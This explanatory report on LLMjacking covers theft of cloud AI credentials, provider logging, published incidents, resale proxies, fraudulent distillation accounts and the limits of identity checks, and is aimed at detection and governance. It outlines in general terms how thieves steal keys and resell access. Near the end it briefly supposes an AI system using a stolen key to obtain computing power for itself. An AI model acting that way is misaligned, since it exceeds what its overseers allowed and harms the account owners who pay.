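# Monitoring cloud AI usage to detect misuse through stolen credentials

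## How AI compute is rented, accessed and recorded

AI models run on specialised chips, which cloud companies install by the thousand in data centres and rent out over the internet. Companies that rent out computing power this way are called compute providers, and the largest include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Because their customers' work runs on their machines, compute providers can record who uses AI, how much they use and, within limits, what they use it for. Several proposals for governing AI therefore give compute providers a role. For example, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they keep usage records, verify who their customers are and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules.

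Cloud providers attribute all activity on an account to the company that opened it. If someone steals the company's password or key, the provider attributes the thief's requests to the company too, and the company pays for them. Security researchers call this LLMjacking when the thief uses the access to run AI models. Whether the provider's records could expose the thief depends on what they contain, which varies with the kind of service the company bought and the settings it chose.

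### Two ways of buying AI compute

An infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) provider rents out machines. The customer picks a configuration, such as a group of computers with eight AI chips each, pays for the hours and installs whatever software it chooses. It might train a model, run one it already has, or do something unrelated to AI.

A hosted-model service lets customers use a trained model without managing the machines it runs on. The customer's program sends text or images to the provider over the internet, and the provider runs the model and sends back the answer. Providers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. AWS sells this access as Bedrock and Microsoft sells it as Foundry Models.

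The research literature is divided in the same way. Heim and colleagues write about infrastructure services and exclude ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they add that their measures could help there too. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on pre-built models. A study of stolen credentials needs to cover both, because a thief can rent machines in the owner's name as well as send prompts to a hosted model. On a rented machine, the provider can measure activity from outside, such as power draw and network traffic, but does not normally look at the customer's code or data. In a hosted-model service, each request passes through the provider's own software.

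### From request to bill

Suppose a company's program uses a hosted model to summarise customer complaints. The program sends a request to an endpoint, an internet address where the provider accepts requests. The request contains the complaint, an instruction and the name of the model, along with an API key, a secret string that the provider uses to identify which account to serve and bill.

The provider's software looks up the key to find the account it belongs to (authentication), then checks whether the key may use that model (authorisation). If both checks succeed, the model processes the text and the provider returns the summary. The software also counts the input and output tokens, multiplies them by the price and adds the result to the account's bill.

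A sample entry in AWS's documentation records a request with 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. At assumed prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the request would cost about ten cents.

Javadi and colleagues found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for their image-analysis services based on the number of calls. They point out that such billing already involves some monitoring, which gives a provider a starting point if it later wants to look for abuse.

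With an infrastructure service, the customer uses a credential to order machines, and the provider starts them and bills by machine type and hours. The customer's software may then run for weeks without sending the provider individual requests.

### What a credential proves

A credential is anything that proves to a computer system that a request is permitted, such as a password, an API key, or an access token, which is often a temporary pass that the system issues after a login. A successful check tells the provider that the request carries a valid credential with permission to use the service, but not who sent the request. A copied key works exactly as the original does, and the owner still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed.

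Credentials sit inside a hierarchy. At the top is the account, which belongs to a legal customer and receives the bill. Inside the account are users, some of them employees and others merely labels for programs. Each user may hold one or more keys. A sample entry in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* contains all three levels: a twelve-digit account number, a user name within that account, and the identifier of the access key that signed the request. (The identifier is not the secret itself, so an investigator can read the log without being able to use the key.)

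How a company issues credentials affects whether its logs can distinguish one user from another. According to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*, a standard API key works through a single service account, an identity that belongs to a program. If twenty employees share such a key, the log records all their requests under that one identity. If each employee or program signs in with its own credentials, the log records them separately, and Google Cloud recommends this arrangement to customers who need to tell users apart. An outsider using the shared key would be logged under the same identity as the employees. If the outsider used one employee's credentials instead, the requests would appear under that employee's name, and the company could ask the employee about them.

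Logs often contain evidence besides the credential. The most useful is probably the IP address, the number that identifies the internet connection a request came from. But nothing in a typical log entry, including the IP address, identifies a person, and Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the information that providers collect about them.

### The layers of record

Heim and colleagues interviewed compute providers and read their privacy policies to learn what data the providers already collect. Their data categories suit infrastructure services. The table adds two layers that hosted-model services make possible: the key log (the record of requests made with one credential) and the text of prompts and outputs.

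| Layer | What it contains | Is it there by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses and times of access | Yes |
| Billing | Type of machine and hours, or number of tokens | Yes |
| Cluster measurements | Power use, traffic between linked computers | Yes |
| Node measurements | How hard the chips in a single computer are working | At some providers |
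| Key log | Time, source, service called and amount used, request by request | Depends on the cloud and the customer's settings |
| Prompts and outputs | What the user asked and what the model answered | Generally not in the customer's logs |

Infrastructure providers can measure usage, but they design their systems so that they typically cannot retain or inspect the customer's underlying code and data.

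The key log matters most for detecting theft because it is the first layer that distinguishes individual requests. The three large cloud providers handle it differently.

AWS has two endpoints for its hosted models. It logs model calls on the older one from the day the customer opens the account, at no extra charge. Each entry gives the identity behind the request, the IP address, the time and the model. AWS keeps these entries for 90 days, according to its *Working with CloudTrail event history*, and a customer who wants a longer record has to set up storage for it. On the other endpoint, AWS logs model calls only if the customer asks for it and pays, according to its *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Two companies using the same model on AWS could therefore have very different evidence after a theft, depending on which endpoint was called and whether they had paid for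 logging.

When a model on the older endpoint streams its answer piece by piece, AWS writes one log entry for the request and a second when the answer is complete, because the number of tokens isn't known until then. Counting entries would therefore overstate the number of requests, even in a full log.

Microsoft automatically counts the requests and tokens that go to each model, by region and by deployment (the customer's own named copy of a model). None of the listed breakdowns is by key or caller. The totals remain available for 93 days by default. To log individual requests, the customer must first configure what Microsoft calls a diagnostic setting. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*, a guide to an earlier version of the service, states that the system does not store these logs until then. Cost figures reach the customer's billing page about five hours late.

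Google Cloud also leaves it to the customer to enable the log of model calls. That log holds the caller's IP address and identity but no token counts, which are in a different log that lacks the IP address. An investigator would have to match entries from the two logs to find out how many tokens went to an unfamiliar address. However, Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information* states that customers cannot disable the log of administrative changes, such as edits to a configuration.

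Prompts and outputs are even harder to obtain. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a function that stores both in full, along with token counts and the caller's identity, but AWS leaves it off by default and offers it only on the older endpoint. Microsoft's ordinary request logs omit the text, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*, the manual for a product that reads those logs. A customer who wants the text must route its traffic through a separate gateway service. Google Cloud can store the text for a sample of requests, but the table it uses omits the caller's IP address and identity.

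These settings affect only the copy that the customer can read, and the provider may well hold more. It needs token counts for billing whatever the customer has chosen, and the privacy policies that Heim and colleagues read allow the collection of IP addresses and device details for purposes that include dealing with fraud and abuse. It is unclear from the public manuals how much of this a provider keeps for each request, or for how long. This makes it harder to base regulation on such records, because a rule requiring providers to hand over "their logs" could cover quite different data at different companies.

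### Who looks after the keys

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under the shared responsibility model. AWS's *Shared responsibility* distinguishes security "of" the cloud, which is AWS's job, from security "in" the cloud, which is the customer's. AWS protects the buildings, the hardware and the software that keeps customers apart. On a rented machine, the customer is responsible for nearly everything else, including the operating system and its updates. In a managed service, AWS also handles the operating system, which leaves the customer much less to do.

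The customer still decides who may use the service and with what permissions. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* states that, whatever the type of service, the customer remains responsible for its data, devices, accounts and access management. So the customer largely decides where a key is stored, how many people know it, what it can do and when to replace it.

Cloud providers sell or supply tools to detect misuse. AWS GuardDuty, for instance, analyses logs for suspicious activity, such as a user logging in from a new location, but the customer has to enable it. A small firm that has never thought about stolen keys may not keep logs or have anyone to review them.

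There is a reasonable case for this division because only the customer knows whom it has hired, which contractors have left and whether a product launch explains a rise in usage. The provider, however, receives every request and can compare different customers' accounts, which no customer can do. A log entry alone does not show whether a use was permitted.

### Unauthorised use and harmful use

Unauthorised use means use of an account by someone who lacks its owner's permission, whatever the purpose. Harmful use means use for a damaging or forbidden purpose, whoever the user is. Either can occur without the other, though discussions of "misuse" often conflate them.

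| | Harmless purpose | Harmful purpose |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner permits the user** | An employee summarises sales reports on the company's key | An employee plans a fraud on a valid key |
| **Owner does not permit the user** | A stranger writes school essays on a stolen key | A stranger writes scam messages on a stolen key |

The stranger who uses the key for school essays also does damage, because the owner gets the bill. "Harmless" in the table refers only to what the model produces. A check on content would not flag those essays, and the fraudulent employee would pass a check on who is using the key.

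Some cases are borderline. An employee who runs a hobby project on the company's key is unauthorised only if the company objects, and the requests look the same either way. A contractor who still uses a company key a month after the contract ended is unauthorised, but the provider cannot know that the contract is over.

Much of the writing on monitoring concerns the upper right-hand cell. Javadi and colleagues define their task as finding possible misuse by customers, and one of their warning signs is a high rate of requests to a face-recognition service, which might indicate mass surveillance. A thief using a customer's account could produce the same burst of requests, and if the provider assumes the account holder sent them, it will question, and perhaps punish, the victim.

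### A company with one key

In an invented example, a company uses a hosted model through a single API key and spends an average of $2,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $400. The standard deviation measures how far daily spending typically strays from the average. If daily spending follows a bell curve, it falls between $1,600 and $2,400 on about two days in three, and between $1,200 and $2,800 on about 95 days in 100.

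Then a thief copies the key and spends $5,000 a day, while the company's own use continues as before. Average daily spending rises from $2,000 to $7,000. The thief's spending is 2.5 times the company's and 12.5 times the standard deviation. At ten cents a request, the company sends about 20,000 requests a day and the thief about 50,000. The account name, billing address and key do not change. Microsoft's customers wait roughly five hours for a charge to appear on the billing page, and a thief spending at a steady rate would run up about $1,040 in charges in that time.

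## What thieves have done with stolen AI access

Most published cases of LLMjacking involve much larger sums than the $5,000 a day the thief spent in the invented example, and in many of them the thief sold the access to other people. Security companies reported nearly all of these cases. They learn of a theft when a victim asks for help, an intruder breaks into a decoy system, or stolen access is offered for sale.

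### The first description, May 2024

Sysdig, a cloud-security company, coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes intruders who stole cloud credentials from a computer running an out-of-date web framework and used them to try to reach Anthropic's Claude models through the victim's cloud account. Their software could check credentials for ten AI services, including AWS Bedrock, Azure and OpenAI.

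AWS's log of model calls recorded the attempts, including the caller's identity, IP address and program name. The program name matched an open-source proxy, which forwards requests from many users to a model without showing them the key. Brucato took this as a sign that the intruders meant to sell access. They ran no real queries while checking the credentials, so the first published case of LLMjacking did not produce a large bill.

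Brucato's figure of over $46,000 a day is a worst-case calculation. AWS at that time let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2. Brucato averaged the prices of input and output tokens to get $0.016 per thousand, which makes $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Four regions come to $46,080. To reach that total, a thief would have to run at the limit in all four regions for 24 hours without being stopped. Brucato also points out that a thief who uses up the whole quota locks the owner out of the models, and a company might notice its programs failing before it noticed the cost.

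A few months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that requests increased tenfold during July 2024 and that the number of IP addresses taking part in such attacks doubled over the first half of the year. These numbers cover only the attacks Sysdig could see, and a few busy intruders could account for such an increase.

### Decoys and a two-minute burst

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up decoy computers, called honeypots, that exist only to attract intruders. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report 35,000 attack sessions on these decoys between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day.

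Researchers traced part of the traffic to an organised business. Bots searched the internet for AI servers that anyone could reach. Other machines tested these servers, typically two to eight hours later. A website then sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60 percent below the list price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

However, the 35,000 sessions are weak evidence about stolen keys. The decoys imitated servers that their owners had left open, so visitors didn't need a key. Also, by late January, 60 percent of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to a company's files and databases. Cohen and Fogel's findings are more useful on the resale business, because they followed the access from its discovery to the shop that sold it.

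Business Standard's *LLMJacking* recounts a theft with a real credential that CrowdStrike, another security company, documented in May 2026. The intruder had a long-term access key for an identity in the victim's cloud account. The account did not at first allow that identity to use AI models, so the intruder obtained wider permissions and completed the remaining steps in the administrative console.

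Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes, or about 1,700 a second, until throttling slowed them down. Throttling limits how many requests a customer may send in a given time. It caps the damage per minute, but it applies to the owner and the thief alike and doesn't show which of them is sending the requests.

The requests varied in length and went to several models in several regions. CrowdStrike concluded that many came from customers of a resale service, whose traffic the intruder was routing through the victim's account.

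CrowdStrike also distinguishes LLMjacking from what it calls cost harvesting, where an attacker runs up a large bill to hurt the victim. The victim will almost certainly find out. A thief who wants to keep using the models has reason to keep the bill small and avoid detection.

### Google's cases of 2026

The fullest record so far is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026. It comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks hackers, and Mandiant, a Google business that helps companies after break-ins. Mandiant had responded to multiple incidents that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. The incidents involved several clouds and several model companies, according to 聯合新聞網's *Google 威脅情報小組警示：LLM 劫持正興起*, so the problem is not limited to Google's services.

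According to figures quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in individual incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before the thief lost access. The invented company, at $2,000 a day, would take 50 days to spend $100,000. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes, but the Google passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine describes large spikes "in a matter of hours".

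One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in token costs, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. The stolen keys supplied Jet Night, a service that resells access to models. That is more than 17 calls a second. If the calls account for the whole bill, each cost a little under $2, almost twenty times as much as the ten-cent request in the earlier example. A call can cost that much with an expensive model and a very long prompt or answer.

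The bill may cover a longer period than those eight hours of calls. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, written after a briefing by a Google analyst, gives the calls and the cost as separate facts. Google's general statement about charges "exceeding $100,000 in a single day" would also be an odd way to describe cases that included one victim losing nearly ten times that within a day.

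With a five-hour billing delay like Microsoft's, a thief who made 500,000 calls at a steady pace over eight hours would have finished more than 300,000 before the first charge appeared.

CrowdStrike's intruder sent requests about a hundred times as fast as this. The victim may not have lost money a hundred times as fast, because a request can be anything from a few words to a whole book.

In several incidents that Mandiant investigated, the intruders used stolen keys to switch on AI services that the victim had not been using. Such a company has no normal AI usage to compare with, and perhaps nobody who checks for any. But its first AI charge should be a surprise, and switching on a service is an administrative change, which Google Cloud logs regardless of the customer's settings. Mandiant first advises companies to watch for such changes.

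The report describes other, similar cases. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 got in through a badly configured service account key, tried to create more keys and enable more services, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another intruder signed victims' accounts up for pay-as-you-go agreements and chose premium models. A third fed a company's access into a resale operation, whose customers used up the company's quotas.

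Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes cases in which victims accidentally exposed credentials. Thieves connected the credentials to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before the victims contained the theft. Neither Unit 42 nor Google names the victims, so they may be reporting some of the same incidents.

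Victims can also be very small. The consulting firm KPMG cites a three-person development team in Mexico that usually paid Google $180 a month. After someone stole its key, the team owed over $82,000 for 48 hours of use. The story is based on the developer's own account, though VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days* notes that The Register and TechSpot also reported it. The developer says Google's support staff cited the shared responsibility model and left the team with the charges.

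The team had been spending $180 a month, or about $6 a day, and the theft multiplied that daily spending nearly 7,000 times. Anyone who looked at a daily total would have noticed immediately, but victims like this one have nobody looking while the charges build up.

### Renting machines in the victim's name

Most published cases concern hosted models, but a stolen credential may also give access to an account's infrastructure. Google described an example in an earlier report, dated 8 September 2026, which ITmedia summarises in *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*.

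A developer at one organisation accidentally exposed an access token for GitHub, a website where programmers store code. An intruder used the token to get into the organisation's Google Cloud account, switched on Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for companies, and set up an AI system that outsiders could reach. The intruder also ran AI software on the organisation's data.

Then the intruder asked Google for a larger quota of Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and started several large machines, each with 48 virtual processors. The machines kept running at the victim's expense.

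A log of model calls would have captured only part of this activity, because it does not record work on rented machines. The request for more GPUs was made in an existing customer's name, and customers with growing AI projects normally want more chips.

Some intruders run their own models in a victim's cloud instead of using hosted ones. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of installing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, inside clouds it had broken into. The prompts then stay inside the victim's cloud and no model company receives them, which Techzine gives as the group's reason for working this way. Only the infrastructure provider has any record of the activity, and that record shows the machines used and the hours they ran.

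### How the resale trade works

In many of these cases, one person steals the key and another uses the model. GTIG sees some groups breaking into companies while others run what it calls "LLM mixers", services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. In one investigation, it watched two separate groups divide the work this way. Unit 42 calls similar services "transfer stations".

Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* describes how a reseller uses stolen keys to serve its customers. A customer pays the reseller for a subscription and sends a prompt to the reseller's server, which forwards it to the model with one of the stolen keys. The model's answer returns to the customer through the same server. The reseller keeps the subscription fee, and the company that owns the key pays for the tokens.

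A customer who buys access from a reseller never handles the stolen key and may not know it exists. The victim's logs would normally show the address of the server that made the call, which gives an investigator some information about the reseller but none about the customer. Only the reseller can connect a prompt to the person who wrote it, and Unit 42 mentions resellers who take anonymous payment. A provider that traced a harmful prompt through its own records would reach the company whose key was stolen, which would not know the person responsible.

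Prices vary widely. Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, compared with $100 to $250 for a comparable legitimate subscription. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, mentions discounts of up to 97 percent on underground markets. These figures and the 40 to 60 percent that Cohen and Fogel found probably refer to different products, since some sellers sell whole accounts and others sell access by the request.

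GTIG believes that Jet Night could only make a profit at its price with stolen keys. The price alone would not prove this, because a reseller can also save money by sending prompts to a worse model than the one advertised, which Unit 42 warns transfer stations may do. But GTIG also found a thief who was supplying Jet Night with stolen keys, which is much stronger evidence.

Demand seems strong. ITmedia reports that the numbers of buyers and sellers of AI accounts both rose sharply in 2026 on the underground forums that GTIG watches, and that the average price more than doubled. Jamie Collier, the Google analyst whose briefing Infor.pl reported, said that personal accounts fetch little on these forums, but company accounts are worth paying for. KPMG suggests that one reason is that some company keys have no spending cap.

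Sellers get new credentials in many ways. Some thieves search public code for keys that programmers have left there by mistake. Others infect programmers' computers with malware that reads the settings files of AI tools, where keys are often stored unencrypted. Unit 42 describes poisoned software packages that collect credentials from every machine where a programmer installs them. In one campaign from Google's September report, an intruder used AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Many of those credentials may have been unrelated to AI services.

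According to Unit 42, many of the final customers are software developers looking for cheap access, and restrictions on where model companies sell their services add to the demand. It adds that states could use the same services to improve their own models. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, worries more about criminals and spies, who can attack companies with AI they get for almost nothing while defenders pay full price.

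All of these uses are unauthorised, but only some are harmful in the sense used in the earlier table. A student doing homework, a programmer fixing bugs and a fraudster writing scam messages may all use the same stolen key within a minute. Crystal Morin, a strategist at Sysdig, told IT Brew in *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that in about two years the uses had moved from homework to building tools for attacks. She was describing the range of uses Sysdig had seen, and there is no public count of how much traffic each accounts for.

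### The thefts that nobody noticed

Published cases are all ones that somebody noticed, usually because of a bill or a surge in usage, so quiet thefts are probably under-represented. Morin says a thief who doesn't use an extremely large number of tokens "might fly under the radar", and gives two billion tokens a day as an amount that would be noticeable. At the price assumed earlier, $5 per million input tokens, that would cost $10,000 a day. Hultquist thinks thieves have an unusually good opportunity now, because companies are only beginning to learn how much AI they will use and can't easily tell a theft from growth in their own use.

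Published cases could overstate how often thieves use stolen keys heavily, because owners are more likely to notice heavy use. Suppose thieves steal 100 keys and use ten of them heavily, at $100,000 a day, and the other 90 lightly, at $50 a day. If the owners notice the theft of all ten heavily used keys but only nine of the others, the published record would contain 19 cases and omit the other 81. More than half of the published cases would involve heavy use, although only a tenth of all the thefts did.

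Nobody knows whether the real proportions are close to these. Each method of finding cases misses some kinds of cases, and other methods can catch some of those.

| How the cases come to light | Who reports them | What this would tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Victims call for help | Google, Unit 42 | Thefts too small to stand out on a bill |
| Intruders attack decoys | Cohen and Fogel | Thefts of real keys from particular companies |
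| Analysts watch underground markets | Google | Thieves who keep the access for themselves |
| Someone reads the cloud logs | Brucato | Accounts whose owners keep no logs or never open them |

There is some evidence that owners and AI companies catch many stolen keys. LB.ua reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if the first account stops working, because AI companies look for signs of this kind of abuse. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and GTIG thinks the likely cause was that victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys. But resellers push as much traffic as they can through each key, so their keys are the most likely to attract attention. The outages are therefore weak evidence of whether anyone would catch a thief who takes one key and uses it modestly for months.

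Commercial interest also affects which cases get published, since a company that sells security products has much more reason to publicize a theft that cost the victim a million dollars than one that cost $300. Sysdig, Pillar Security, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks all sell products against this kind of theft, and Unit 42's article lists several of its parent company's products after the advice. Google sells security services too, as well as the cloud accounts and models that some of the thieves were after. The incidents still shouldn't be dismissed, because Sysdig, Unit 42 and Google independently describe the same method of resale through a proxy.

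The growth in reported cases is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Collier said that Google saw only a few incidents at the start of 2026 and an organised trade by the autumn. Theft has probably increased, as the rise in forum activity also suggests. But more victims now know what LLMjacking is and whom to call, which would raise the number of reports even if thefts stayed the same. To estimate how many thefts go unnoticed, someone would have to pick accounts at random, regardless of their bills, and search their logs for users the owner did not recognise.

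## What customer identity checks can and cannot show

A provider has some record of who opened each account, and several proposals for governing AI would require providers to check that record properly through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. In these checks, which come from banking, a company verifies a customer's legal identity before or during service. KYC checks can catch customers who lie about who they are, but they are much less useful when someone else is using an honest customer's key.

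### Egan and Heim's scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government make cloud companies run KYC checks on their largest AI customers. They wanted to prevent Chinese companies from renting advanced chips that US export controls stopped them from buying, and to give the government a reliable way of knowing who was training the most powerful models.

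The scheme would apply to customers whose AI work passes a threshold measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with decimals). Providers can estimate a customer's total because they already bill by chip and by hour. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of computation used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold would give the provider time to finish its checks before the customer crossed it.

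The provider would ask for the company's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also ask for the name, date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would check the answers against government registries and ask what the company wanted the computing power for.

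After that, the provider would keep records of the customers it had served and refused, and report any who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include being on a US sanctions list, unclear funding, IP addresses in a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than leading models need. The government could also order a provider to pause or end a customer's service. Egan and Heim consider this an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time, but nobody can take back an exported chip.

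Egan and Heim acknowledge several limits. Their scheme covers training and leaves open how to oversee inference, the running of finished models. It would miss smaller models that can still be dangerous. Providers would also struggle to verify what a customer says it is doing, because they normally can't look at its code or data.

Most of the published thefts involved running finished models, so the scheme would not cover them. They were also far too small. With the thief at work, the invented company from earlier spends $7,000 a day, and at that rate it would take almost 20 years to spend $50 million. A victim losing $100,000 a day would take 500 days. (Dollars are only a rough guide here, since the scheme counts operations.)

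### The banking rules behind it

US banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, assess each customer's risk, and look more closely at the risky ones. They must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury. These duties come mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001.

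Egan and Heim draw some warnings from this history. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Some customers then split their transactions to stay below the reporting threshold. Compliance cost US financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

Only some of these duties concern identity. A passport check when an account is opened does not stop a thief who later uses the customer's card. Banks are more likely to notice the thief through monitoring, which continues for as long as the account exists.

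Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would also monitor for customers that buy much more computing power than their projects should need, or use it in ways that don't fit the stated purpose. A thief using a customer's stolen credentials could cause either pattern, and if the thief was in a country of concern, the victim might match the high-risk profile and be reported to the government.

### The US rule of 2024 and what followed

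In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed identity checks for a much larger group of customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American providers of infrastructure services to verify who their foreign customers are. The bureau was worried about foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones.

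The identity checks would apply however much computing a customer uses, even on a free trial. Each provider would write its own customer identification programme, but all would have to collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account. Providers would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They would collect the same details from American customers but would not have to verify them. Foreign resellers would have to run similar checks on their own customers. Providers with good security practices could apply for an exemption.

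The proposal would also require providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks.

The rule would be of limited use against stolen keys. It covers infrastructure services and would probably not apply to hosted models. It also would not require anyone to verify an American company's account, which a foreign thief could take over.

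The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. An unofficial tracker of Federal Register documents showed no final rule in February 2026. The rule's status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. The proposal relied on two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the AI training reports. The order behind the identity checks dates from his first term.

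The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on remote access to chips, on 12 January 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology if that use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025) argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security currently has no authority to require a licence for such use.

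The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The Senate has its own text, which IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that the bill was still moving through Congress on 30 July 2026. Whether the Senate has voted since is unconfirmed.

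A licensing law would give providers a strong reason to find out who their customers are. But if an intruder uses an American company's account, the provider's records show an American customer, so the provider has no reason to ask for a licence.

### From the account holder to the user

Anyone who expects an identity check to reveal who is using an account is relying on an argument with two premises:

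1. The check identifies the account holder.
2. The account holder is the user.
3. Therefore, the check identifies the user.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For a company account, the second premise should be that the user is the account holder or someone the holder has permitted, because a company can only use its account through people.

A stolen key makes the second premise false even in this looser form. Collecting more documents, checking more registries and interviewing every director would make the first premise more certain, but not the second. If the provider had verified everything about the invented company before the theft, every item in its file would still be correct afterwards, and the thief's 50,000 requests a day would arrive under a verified name.

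Identity records lead to the wrong party when an account is stolen. This is rare overall, because almost all accounts are used by people whom the holder permits, but it is much more common among accounts that someone has a reason to investigate. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and thieves have taken over 100 of them. Perfect identity records would lead to the right customer for 99.99 percent of accounts. But if the provider investigates 200 accounts for suspicious activity and 80 of them turn out to be stolen, the same records would lead to the wrong party in 40 percent of the investigations.

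Repeating the identity check every year wouldn't reveal stolen credentials, because the real company would pass each time. A check at the moment of use, such as a code sent to an employee's phone, could help when a person logs in. API keys are harder to protect this way because they let programs send requests when nobody is present.

Egan and Heim also mention AI systems that might try to obtain computing power for themselves, and suggest checking that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account. This check has the same difficulty, because an AI system with a stolen key would be using a legitimate legal entity's account.

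### False identities, front companies and stolen accounts

The value of an identity check depends on how the offender got the account.

| How the offender got access | Are the holder's details true? | Does the holder permit the use? | What could a stricter check do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened an account under a false identity | No | Yes, the holder is the offender | Expose the lie |
| Opened an account through a front company | Yes, but they hide who is in control | Yes | Reveal the owners |
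| Took over a genuine account | Yes | No | Nothing |

In the largest published example of fraudulently opened accounts, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. The accounts were used for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

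Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so these companies could not have become customers under their own names. Anthropic says they used commercial proxy services that resell access. One such service managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Registration details evidently did not reveal who was behind the accounts. Anthropic instead relied on IP addresses, information attached to requests, and signs of coordination between accounts. For DeepSeek, these signs included shared payment methods and matching traffic patterns. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

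These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic doesn't explain what the applicants claimed about themselves, so some accounts may have belonged to real people or front companies. Still, the accounts were fraudulent from the start, so a stricter check at registration could have detected the fraud.

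A front company is harder to catch. It is a real company with a registered address, and it may truthfully name its directors. The check has to find the people who control it, which is why Egan and Heim want information on beneficial owners. They hoped for help from a new FinCEN rule requiring companies registered in the United States to report their owners to the government. That help is now much weaker, because in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States. A front company could also spread ownership among five people with 20 percent each, so that none would reach the 25 percent threshold. The provider would then have to work out who exercised "substantial control", which is much harder than finding out who owns the shares.

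When a thief takes over a genuine account, the customer records are accurate and name the real owner. The account may also be years old and have a good payment record, which makes the provider less likely to suspect it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a robust criminal market for stolen infrastructure accounts, many of them dormant. The real owner of a dormant account has little reason to log in and notice that someone else is using it.

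### The advisory committee's criticism

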